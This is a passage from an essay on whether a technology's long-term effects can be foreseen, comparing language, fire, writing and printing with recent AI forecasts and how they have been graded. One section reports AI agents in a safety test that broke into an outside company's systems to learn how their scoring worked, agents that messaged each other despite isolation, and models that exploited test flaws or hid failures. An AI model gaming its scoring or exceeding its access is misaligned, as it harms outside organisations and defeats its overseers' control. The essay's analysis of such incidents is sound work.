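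Miyagawa has since used similar reasoning to move his own date back. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) used genetic studies to estimate that the human population first split about 135,000 years ago. All the resulting branches have language, so their common ancestors probably had the capacity for it by then, and it could be much older. Miyagawa also told Discover that *Homo sapiens* shares genetic changes from around 400,000 years ago with Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. He believes these changes greatly increased the number of connections in the brain, though he accepts that this does not prove they led to language. In *On the antiquity of language*, Dediu and Levinson (2013) argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and that it goes back about half a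 million years.

The dispute is hard to settle because, as *On the Evolving Biology of Language* notes, genes, fossils and artefacts provide no direct evidence of how people talked.

The dispute affects the argument about AI, which depends on there having been first speakers. No generation was the first to talk if speech developed gradually over hundreds of thousands of years, but if grammar appeared quickly, one generation may have been the first to have it. Something like this happened in Nicaragua from the late 1970s, when deaf children met at new schools and created a sign language, which became richer as younger children joined them. The children wanted to talk to one another and had no reason to think about what their language might lead to.

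On almost any of these dates, tens of thousands of years passed before people began farming, about 12,000 years ago, and built the first cities some thousands of years later. *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes humans living in small bands for most of the last 300,000 years and struggling to accumulate knowledge. Predicting cities from speech would therefore have meant looking thousands of generations ahead. Failure to do that is very weak evidence about whether people can forecast AI's effects over the next forty years.

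### What the silence of prehistory can show

As far as anyone knows, nobody invented speech or decided whether to adopt it, whereas identifiable companies build AI and governments can decide what to allow. European philosophers before the eighteenth century generally assumed that God had given language to humans, according to The Conversation's *Language could be humankind's most impressive technological invention*. Scientific American's *The Cultural Origins of Language* recounts that in the 1860s the Société de Linguistique de Paris banned discussion of how language evolved, possibly to keep out speculation.

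A more serious problem is that detailed forecasting needs language. A chimpanzee can carry a stone to a tree where it expects to find nuts, but language lets people discuss things that do not exist yet, as Literary Hub's *The Murky Story of Our First Storytellers* observes. Before people had language, nobody could have made a forecast about law, however predictable law was. Their failure to do so would not show that the consequences of language were unforeseeable to someone who had the means to forecast them.

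If an early speaker had forecast the consequences of language, no record would survive, because language is far older than writing, which goes back little more than 5,000 years. The lack of recorded forecasts is therefore not evidence about whether those consequences were foreseeable. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they were. The chance of finding no recorded forecast is 100 per cent either way, so by Bayes' rule the new estimate is (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), which is still 50 per cent. Any other starting estimate would also stay the same.

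A lack of surviving forecasts is better evidence that a technology's consequences were unforeseeable if people could write when it appeared. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a clear forecast about printing survives if its consequences were foreseeable, and a 10 per cent chance if they were not, since somebody might have guessed. If we start with a 50 per cent estimate that they were foreseeable, a thorough search that finds no such forecast lowers it to about 31 per cent, and finding one raises it to about 86 per cent.

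### Missing concepts

People who use early language as a precedent can reply that their argument doesn't need a record of what the first speakers expected. The first speakers had never seen a court or a state and had no concept of either, so they could not have predicted them however clever they were. People today may likewise lack the concepts needed to describe what AI will bring, which would fit Vinge's view of the Singularity.

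Ramez Naam uses the same precedent to reach the opposite conclusion. In a passage quoted in Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he says that if history ever had a singularity, it was the evolution of complex symbolic reasoning, and that people before that point could not have understood modern life at all. But people today have physics, economics and game theory, so he thinks they can understand the world ten million years from now better than those ancestors could have understood the world a few tens of thousands of years ahead of them. Robin Hanson, whom Vinding also quotes, similarly argues that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, a limit humans don't share.

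Naam and Hanson show that people today are much better placed than the first speakers to foresee a technology's consequences, but not that they already have every concept they will need. An educated person in 1800 could think abstractly but had no concept of natural selection or of a computer program. But New Savanna (2017) goes too far in saying that people in the nineteenth century could not have imagined the internet. Mark Twain had no concept of software, yet he imagined part of what the internet would do for its users. In a story published in 1898, he described a "telelectroscope", which used the telephone network to let people watch and discuss events anywhere in the world.

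Nobody can list the concepts they lack, so the possibility that we are missing some is a good reason for modesty. But that reason does not depend on what we know about the origin of speech.

### Fire

*Playing With Fire* (Blank, 2023) lists fire first among inventions whose consequences were unknown at the start. Thompson, in *Why All the ChatGPT Predictions Are Bogus*, describes some of fire's possible consequences. Cooked food gave people more calories, and fire frightened predators away, so people could sleep longer on the ground. In Thompson's account, better food and sleep allowed humans to evolve larger brains over thousands of generations. The theory that cooking drove brain growth is controversial, partly because traces of early fires are rare and hard to interpret.

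If the theory is right, nobody could have foreseen this consequence without understanding evolution. But fire, like language, is weak evidence about foresight because its first users left no record of what they expected. Humans also had a very long time to get used to fire. They were using it about a million years ago, and the oldest evidence that they could light it themselves, reported by archaeologists from Suffolk in December 2025, is about 400,000 years old.

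In a Marginal Revolution post, Cowen jokingly imagines someone objecting, when fire was a new technology, that it would burn everything and kill everybody. Anyone who had watched a grass fire would have known that it stops at a river or at ground that has already burned, and that people elsewhere survive. People could therefore have rejected the prediction of extinction based on what they had seen, without concluding that the future was unknowable.

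### Plato on writing

Writing also helped people accumulate knowledge, and Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, contains a forecast of its effects. In a story Socrates tells, the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that the person who invents an art is not the best judge of the good or harm it will do. He says Theuth is too fond of his invention to see that people who trust in it will stop exercising their memories. He predicts that they will read a great deal without being taught, and seem wise when they are mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions or choose its readers.

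Thamus was right that writing would weaken at least one kind of memory. Plato's contemporary Xenophon wrote of an Athenian whose father had made him learn all of Homer by heart, and few educated people could do this today. But Thamus did not mention what societies would gain from writing, such as governments being able to keep accounts and astronomers being able to use observations from before they were born.

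When Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*, Greeks had been using their alphabet for some four centuries and Egyptians had been writing for more than 2,500 years, so he could already see many of the effects that his king predicts. The passage is therefore better evidence of how an intelligent critic assessed a technology already in wide use than of what could be foreseen at its outset.

### What people expected from printing

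Johannes Gutenberg was printing with metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and this time there are records, which contradict some popular stories. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein found that acclaim for printing far outweighed rejection, although van Creveld writes in *Where Does All That Put AI?* that various groups at first saw it as a catastrophe. In one famous story, Parisians accused Gutenberg's partner Johann Fust of being in league with the devil because his Bibles were identical. Eisenstein, in *Divine Art, Infernal Machine*, thinks such stories are baseless, as are those about printing ruining scribes. Scribes were busier than ever, because rich customers still wanted handwritten books and early printed books needed decorating by hand.

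Many early comments on printing describe only what anyone could see. In 1455 Aeneas Sylvius Piccolomini, who later became pope, praised the pages of a printed Bible because he could read them without his glasses. In 1466 the architect Leon Battista Alberti marvelled that three men could make more than two hundred copies of a book in a hundred days. Churchmen hoped that printing would make prayer books the same everywhere, according to the book passages collected in Whiki's *Eisenstein 2011*.

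Printing had some early opponents. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, Filippo de Strata, a friar in Venice, wrote his first polemic against it in 1473 or 1474, when the city had produced 176 editions in five years. He complained that cheap books corrupted the young and took work from honest scribes, and he wanted the authorities to expel the printers. They did not, and Venice became one of the largest centres of printing in Europe. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius, who had his own book printed, predicted that a book on parchment could last a thousand years but that a printed book on paper would probably last no more than two hundred. Many of Gutenberg's paper Bibles are still in good condition after 570 years.

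Berthold von Henneberg, the Archbishop of Mainz, came much closer to predicting what historians now consider the main consequences of printing. In the mid-1480s he forbade anyone to print German translations of religious and scholarly works without permission, because he feared that uneducated people would misunderstand sacred books. About thirty years later Martin Luther began to challenge the Church, and his German New Testament of 1522 sold out within months. The archbishop understood that printing in everyday language could weaken the clergy's control over how the Bible was interpreted, though he did not predict Protestantism.

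The astronomer Regiomontanus set up a press in Nuremberg in the early 1470s to publish corrected scientific texts. He thought that astronomy needed reform and that errors in handwritten books were holding it back. He also warned that printing faulty copies would do as much harm as printing correct ones did good. He died in 1476, before publishing most of the books he had planned, but printers in Venice brought out his guide to Ptolemy, the leading ancient astronomer, in 1496, and Copernicus learned from it. Regiomontanus expected printing to improve astronomy, but he could not have predicted that the improved astronomy would put the sun at the centre, because nobody had yet done the work that led to that conclusion.

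Cowen's claim that no one at the beginning had any real idea of the changes printing would bring is therefore too strong. But people who foresaw some of the changes could still misjudge the rest. The archbishop thought censorship would solve the problem. Luther told the pope in 1518 that he could not understand how his theses, which he had meant for scholars, had spread so far. Later his followers celebrated printing as a sign that the Antichrist would soon fall and the world would end.

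There seems to be no comparable forecast of newspapers, copyright or modern nationalism from this period, although a historian might still find one.

### Printing and computer networks

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), RAND researcher James Dewar used printing as a precedent for the internet. He explained that printing was the first technology that let one person communicate with many, and that networked computers were the first that let many communicate with many. He looked for parallels in how people preserve, find, own and acquire knowledge. For example, printers made good indexes a selling point, and computers let people search the whole text.

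Printers made as many books in their first fifty years as scribes had made in the previous thousand, yet according to Dewar the important effects of printing were not clear for more than a century. They were also mostly unintended. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible, and Copernicus wanted to correct Ptolemy and help reform the calendar, but their work helped bring about Protestantism and a new picture of the universe. Dewar concluded that the internet would change society just as deeply, that unintended consequences would dominate, and that the full effects would take decades to appear.

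All this seems right so far, but it would have been very hard to prove wrong. His more specific predictions were less accurate. He wrote that copyright "will not work on networked computers". Illegal copying did help to halve the American music industry's revenue after 1999, but the industry recovered by licensing songs to streaming services, a business that depends on copyright. His deliberately cautious scenario for 2010 had 30 per cent of American households online. The real figure was about 70 per cent.

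Dewar's list of abuses that were already happening in 1998 predicted later events much better. It includes unwanted advertising, viruses, users who organised strangers to harass their enemies, and a program that answered any message mentioning Turkey or Armenia with propaganda. Anyone who had expected these abuses to grow with the network would have predicted a good deal about the next 25 years, even without knowing the history of printing.

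Dewar admitted that the parallels did not justify concluding that networks would develop as printing had. He said he had searched for them "aggressively", so it is hard to know how many he would have found by comparing the internet with the telegraph. *The Printing Press as Metaphor* (Graham, 2016) notes that people constantly look for an image of themselves in the past, and that many writers find one in the age of printing. They choose printing because they already know that it changed the world, so they are assuming that the new technology will too. Dewar and Ang's later chapter, *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, presents the comparison more modestly, as an aid to making policy under serious uncertainty.

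Dewar also mentions that a Chinese printer made movable type from baked clay in about 1045. Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377, decades before Gutenberg. Printing did not lead to anything like the Reformation in either country. One reason is that Chinese writing uses thousands of characters, so carved wooden blocks were often more practical than type. Europe also had many rival governments, so an author banned by one could often find a printer under another. Someone who understood only the technology could not have predicted its consequences in all three places.

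### Inventions or successor species

Comparisons with fire and printing put AI in the reference class of inventions. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questions that choice in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen. In his example, one person argues that none of the hundred major inventions since the start of farming killed humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Another argues that more intelligent human species have appeared about a dozen times and wiped out their predecessors each time, so the base rate is about 100 per cent. Alexander borrows the term "reference class tennis" for this kind of exchange, and thinks neither figure means much without a reason to prefer one class.

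The economist Campanella (2024) also treats AI as a species, and expects humans to be dealing with "a second highly intelligent species" once AI moves beyond the human examples it learned from.

Even a safe record across past inventions does not make the probability of disaster zero. If a hundred independent trials with the same risk have all ended safely, the risk per trial could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a risk of that size would produce a hundred safe trials about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Laplace's rule, often used for such cases, puts the chance of disaster on the next trial at 1/102, or about 1 per cent. But the inventions did not all carry the same risk. There was no obvious way for the plough to kill everybody, so its safe record is little evidence about a technology that might.

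The class of successor species has bigger problems. Alexander gives the replacement of *Homo habilis* by *Homo erectus* as an example, but fossils suggest that the two lived in the same part of Kenya for nearly half a million years. *Homo erectus* then survived on Java until about 110,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared in Africa, and nobody has shown that the two met on Java. Some older species may have evolved into newer ones rather than being wiped out. No species created its successor the way engineers build a machine. The successors may not always have been more intelligent either, since Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours.

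Extinction is also the normal fate of a species. If mammal species last about a million years on average and their risk of extinction is constant, a species has about a 14 per cent chance (*e*⁻²) of surviving for two million. So no killer is needed to explain why a species from two million years ago has disappeared.

The best evidence for Alexander's claim comes from the last 60,000 years. The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. *Homo floresiensis* disappeared from the Indonesian island of Flores about 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans reached the region. Competition from modern humans is a plausible cause in both cases, but researchers also consider changes in climate and, for the Neanderthals, very small populations. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa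 get roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. The evidence therefore supports perhaps three or four probable replacements, none of them certain, rather than the dozen exterminations Alexander claims. Still, every other human species is gone, which should worry anyone who thinks AI is like a new species.

A forecaster might take the two base rates at face value, 1 per cent for inventions and 100 per cent for successor species. The overall risk is then about 2 per cent if there is a 1 per cent chance that AI belongs in the species class, and about 11 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about what kind of thing AI is, which neither base rate can supply.

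Vinding disputes a related comparison, that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. He says that individual humans are not better at everything, since chimpanzees have better working memory. The large differences are that humans have symbolic language and build on their ancestors' inventions. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences, which can arise only once. After a species goes from having no science to having some, later progress only adds to it. He also points out that most of this gap opened between early and modern humans, through culture, while the brain changed much less. He concludes that a single machine with a better brain is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else on its own.

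His other evidence comes from chess. Computers took more than four decades to progress from beating a human novice to beating the world champion, so the range of human ability is wide. He cites an estimate that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3,600, only some 700 points above the best human rating ever recorded. A beginner's rating is about 2,500 points below that record.

But a player who is 700 points behind scores less than 2 per cent against the stronger one. In a conflict, humans would take little comfort from the gap being small compared with the range of human ability. Vinding's account of culture can also support the opposite conclusion. If humans got ahead by sharing and storing knowledge, AI systems that can copy their knowledge in seconds might build up a culture much faster than people did. His claim that no further zero-to-one step is possible assumes that people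 could recognise such a step in advance, which they could not do if they lacked the concept for it.

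## What forecasts about AI have got right and wrong

Many people have predicted AI developments by a particular date, and some of those dates have passed. Most of the forecasts that anyone has scored were for less than six years ahead, so they are good evidence of whether people can foresee a technology's near-term effects, but not of whether they miss the later ones.

### A scenario from 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the next five years of AI more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote a history of 2022, then did the same for each year through 2026, assuming the earlier years had happened as he described. A story told this way is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, because each added step makes the whole less likely. His colleague Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI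 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people a specific hypothesis to consider.

One reader graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were right, but only seven of the 16 for 2024. The reader thought the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. These grades are rough, since the reader spent only about an hour on them and changed several after consulting Lifland.

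Collier discussed the whole scenario with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo had expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. He imagined "bureaucracies" in which one copy of a model calls on another and a third reviews the work, which is roughly what developers now call an agent framework. He had also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He says he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

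Kokotajlo was right that useful AI agents would appear in 2025 but wrong about how developers would make them. He thought they would train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. Instead, they trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. This is a small example of predicting an outcome but not how it would come about, though he was looking only four years ahead and predicting a technology rather than its effects.

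Kokotajlo did worse on the supply of chips. He expected the shortage of AI chips to ease by 2024, but it grew, partly because nearly all the new factories were late. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treats the export date as one of a few exceptions to its verdict that "He got it all right." That verdict is generous, and Scott Alexander, who gave it, was by then working with Kokotajlo on a new scenario.

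### The pace of AI 2027

The new scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored its measurable forecasts for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Each score is their estimate of the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50 per cent means that progress was half as fast as forecast.

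The graders put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. The 15 individual forecasts had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but the graders trusted these figures less because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Individual scores could vary as much, depending on the baseline or the date of grading. The length of coding task that AI could do grew at 104 per cent of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but at 66 per cent of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late, and they scored it at 44 per cent. A few months later it was about on schedule, according to a reply from the graders on Second Thoughts.

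The scenario had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the best actual score as 74.5 per cent and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* used a score of 82 per cent from the end of September and called the forecast "remarkably close". The higher score came from letting a model make several attempts at each problem and submitting the one that looked best. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit which found that at least about 82 of the 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem properly might therefore have scored only about 84 per cent, slightly below the forecast.

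In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded its scenario and reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement over the earlier grade may have come from dropping several old forecasts, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been disappointing. If progress runs at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, a leading company will first have AI that it would rather keep than its human programmers in mid-2027, but at 60 per cent this moves to early 2028.

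Measuring how fast events are moving along a predicted path doesn't show whether they have left it. The scenario predicted the state of the technology in China better than the government's response to it. It was nearly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, since one index puts the gap at four months. But it also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power for them, and the graders have seen no sign of this.

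### What larger groups expected

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected faster AI progress than most people did, while larger groups have tended to expect too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with proven records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

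*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer panel run by the same institute. Most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. About half the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an early result. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel what the best AI score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

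The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems from a set of only 15 hard ones. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, and that together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model's score, but the forecast concerned the best score by any model, and a high score by luck is more likely when more models are tested.

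People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
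|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

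Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. This fits the older finding that people predict devices better than their consequences, but the contrast depends partly on how errors are measured. A percentage score cannot pass 100, which limits how large an error can look. On Cybench, the forecasters expected AI to fail 38 per cent of the tasks, and it failed 18 per cent. Their forecast of the failure rate was therefore off by a factor of about two, as was their forecast of revenue.

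The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, and answering 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.25. The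 median forecasts therefore showed no skill on these questions, though three questions are too few to prove much and OpenAI decides its own ratings.

Over one year, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected them later, so we can't yet use that record to judge which group to believe about the next twenty years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when computers could train transformative AI shows how one wrong rate can spoil a careful estimate. Her predictions of company spending and the price of computing were close, according to a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the actual improvement at 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the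 first rate and 243-fold at the second. Her 30 per cent figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had said she was least certain about this part of the forecast.

### Who does the grading

Many of these grades come from the forecasters or their colleagues. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) openly grades its own forecasts for the following year and gives a reason for each grade so that readers can object. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. For the ten made in 2025, it counts two hits, three misses and five in between, so the success rate for that year could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on how strictly those five are graded.

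An outside grader's verdict can go out of date. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) checks eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, which expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade as the leading companies pulled ahead. The scorecard also puts AI revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year, using spring estimates of at least $25 billion for OpenAI and up to $20 billion for Anthropic. But in August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

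### Jobs, productivity and disinformation

ChatGPT is only four years old, so it is too early to check forecasts of AI's later consequences. In 1904, four years after the US Census Bureau first counted cars, nobody could have checked a forecast about how cars would change suburbs or the politics of oil. So far, researchers can mostly measure AI's near-term effects, and forecasters have often been wrong even about those.

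In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than humans could. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who do much besides read scans.

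The best evidence that AI has affected employment concerns young people. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records to follow workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their first version, a year earlier, had reported a relative fall of 13 per cent.

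Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall. Most of the exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home. A firm whose experienced staff work from home may avoid hiring beginners, who learn less when nobody is in the office to teach them, or it may hire remote workers in countries with lower wages. In the first version of the Stanford paper, the fall remained when the economists excluded occupations suited to remote work. This counts against the explanation, though excluding them also left fewer exposed jobs to compare. High interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic may also have contributed.

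Frey and Osborne gave developers of application software about a 4 per cent chance of automation, but young software developers are among those whose employment has fallen most. If AI is responsible, the early forecasts were wrong about which workers it would affect. Later forecasters had already seen the fall begin. The Forecasting Research Institute panel mostly expects the present to continue. It forecasts that people with up to a year's experience will remain about 7 per cent of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023.

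Forecasts about productivity have had a cleaner test. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their task time by 24 per cent. The economists and machine-learning experts METR consulted expected cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

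Those tools are now old. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the figure at four times, on average. The true figure may be anywhere between these estimates, and the 2025 trial is a reason to distrust what programmers say about their own speed. The trial also affected the grading of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario overestimated AI's benefit at the start of 2025 because METR had not yet published the trial. The low score therefore partly reflects a mistake about how much AI was already helping when the scenario was written.

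Forecasters disagree by far more about the whole economy. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a total gain of less than 0.7 per cent over ten years. The measures differ slightly, but the first forecast is still more than twenty times the second, and nobody can tell which is closer before the 2030s.

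Disinformation is the clearest case of a later consequence that forecasters expected but that did not happen. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, AI makes propaganda so cheap and well targeted that Americans split into separate online worlds, and by 2026 liberals and conservatives use different technology. The World Economic Forum's survey of January 2024 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024, although Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure and fact-checkers see only what someone flags.

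Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that AI's influence might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it. This is hard to check because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thinks part of his mistake was political. In 2021 many technology companies leaned left and moderated political speech. He expected them to use AI to moderate more, and conservatives to respond by building their own internet. Instead the companies moderated less, some of them backed Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. The technology he described mostly arrived, but the institutions he expected to use it changed direction. Forecasters can therefore predict compounding consequences that never happen, as well as miss some that do.

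### Agents that exceeded their authority

One reader of the *AI 2027* grading complained that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safe until something goes seriously wrong. That happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that several hundred agents had taken part, and that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

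Researchers had predicted this kind of event long before. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in general terms, about giving machines the wrong purpose. The closest match is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, which argued that a system trained to earn a high score may interfere with the scoring because that can be easier than doing the task. This prediction would have been wrong if capable agents had reliably kept to their tasks.

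But they gave no date and did not predict that hundreds of agents would attack a real company during a safety test. By 2024 such behaviour was also much easier to forecast, because doing so meant extending a trend to stronger models. In September of that year, OpenAI reported that a model given a broken hacking exercise had used a flaw in the test system to get the answer.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. It predicted that training a model to code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker, and that a model would sometimes hide evidence of failure to get better ratings. But it expected the worst of this behaviour only in rigged demonstrations, and said that in late 2025 models in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its graders list one possible exception from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users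 had prompted it.

The incidents do not show that the gloomier forecasts are right. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to seek resources. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun objected to such arguments in 2019, saying that intelligence brings no drive to dominate and that this drive in humans is a product of evolution. Agents that broke into a company to learn how a test was marked are some evidence for Omohundro's argument, since they sought access that their task did not call for. But METR's account of the agents' aims is also consistent with Zador and LeCun's view. Neither side had made a forecast that the break-in could confirm or refute, and it provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be fatal to people.

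Foreseeing the problem didn't prevent it either. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with them, was a founder of OpenAI.

Forecasters were less successful at predicting how the public would react to AI. Public concern was the largest error in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because the survey that *AI 2027* had used as its measure showed no increase. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, public concern was also the largest error in the opposite direction from revenue. The *Update*'s graders said AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure. A reader replied that most people had not heard of the Hugging Face attack or had dismissed it as hype, and that the graders' impression came from the sort of people they talk to. The graders agreed that, without other evidence, readers should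 trust the survey over their impression.

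## What follows for decisions about AI

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI decades before anyone can check a forecast of its later consequences. Tyler Cowen concludes that if nobody can foresee those consequences, society should go ahead with AI. Others who doubt long-range forecasts conclude that society should avoid steps it can't reverse, or prepare for several kinds of trouble at once.

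### Going ahead

In his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen says that for nearly all of his readers' lives, the United States has dominated much of the world, which has kept Americans fairly safe, and no truly radical technology has arrived. He expects AI to end this technological calm, and thinks that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance too.

Cowen thinks there is no "ongoing stasis" option, so he rejects the common practice of weighing AI's risks against life going on as before. He expects some readers to ask whether they would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answers that they will face that kind of uncertainty whatever they do, so they should ask whether they will at least gain something from it.

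He thinks AI could make intelligence more freely available, help with other existential risks, and perhaps extend American leadership a little. If Americans wait, he expects China to build advanced AI and handle the problem of controlling it in its own way. He saw no prospect of an international agreement, since governments could not even make the United Nations work. He supports AI safety research and has funded some of it, but he doesn't want development to wait for the results.

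Cowen is right that life cannot stay as it was in 2022, but society can still change at different speeds and in different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's post at the time that if he had to fly someday and doubted that this plane could land, he would start working on aircraft safety.

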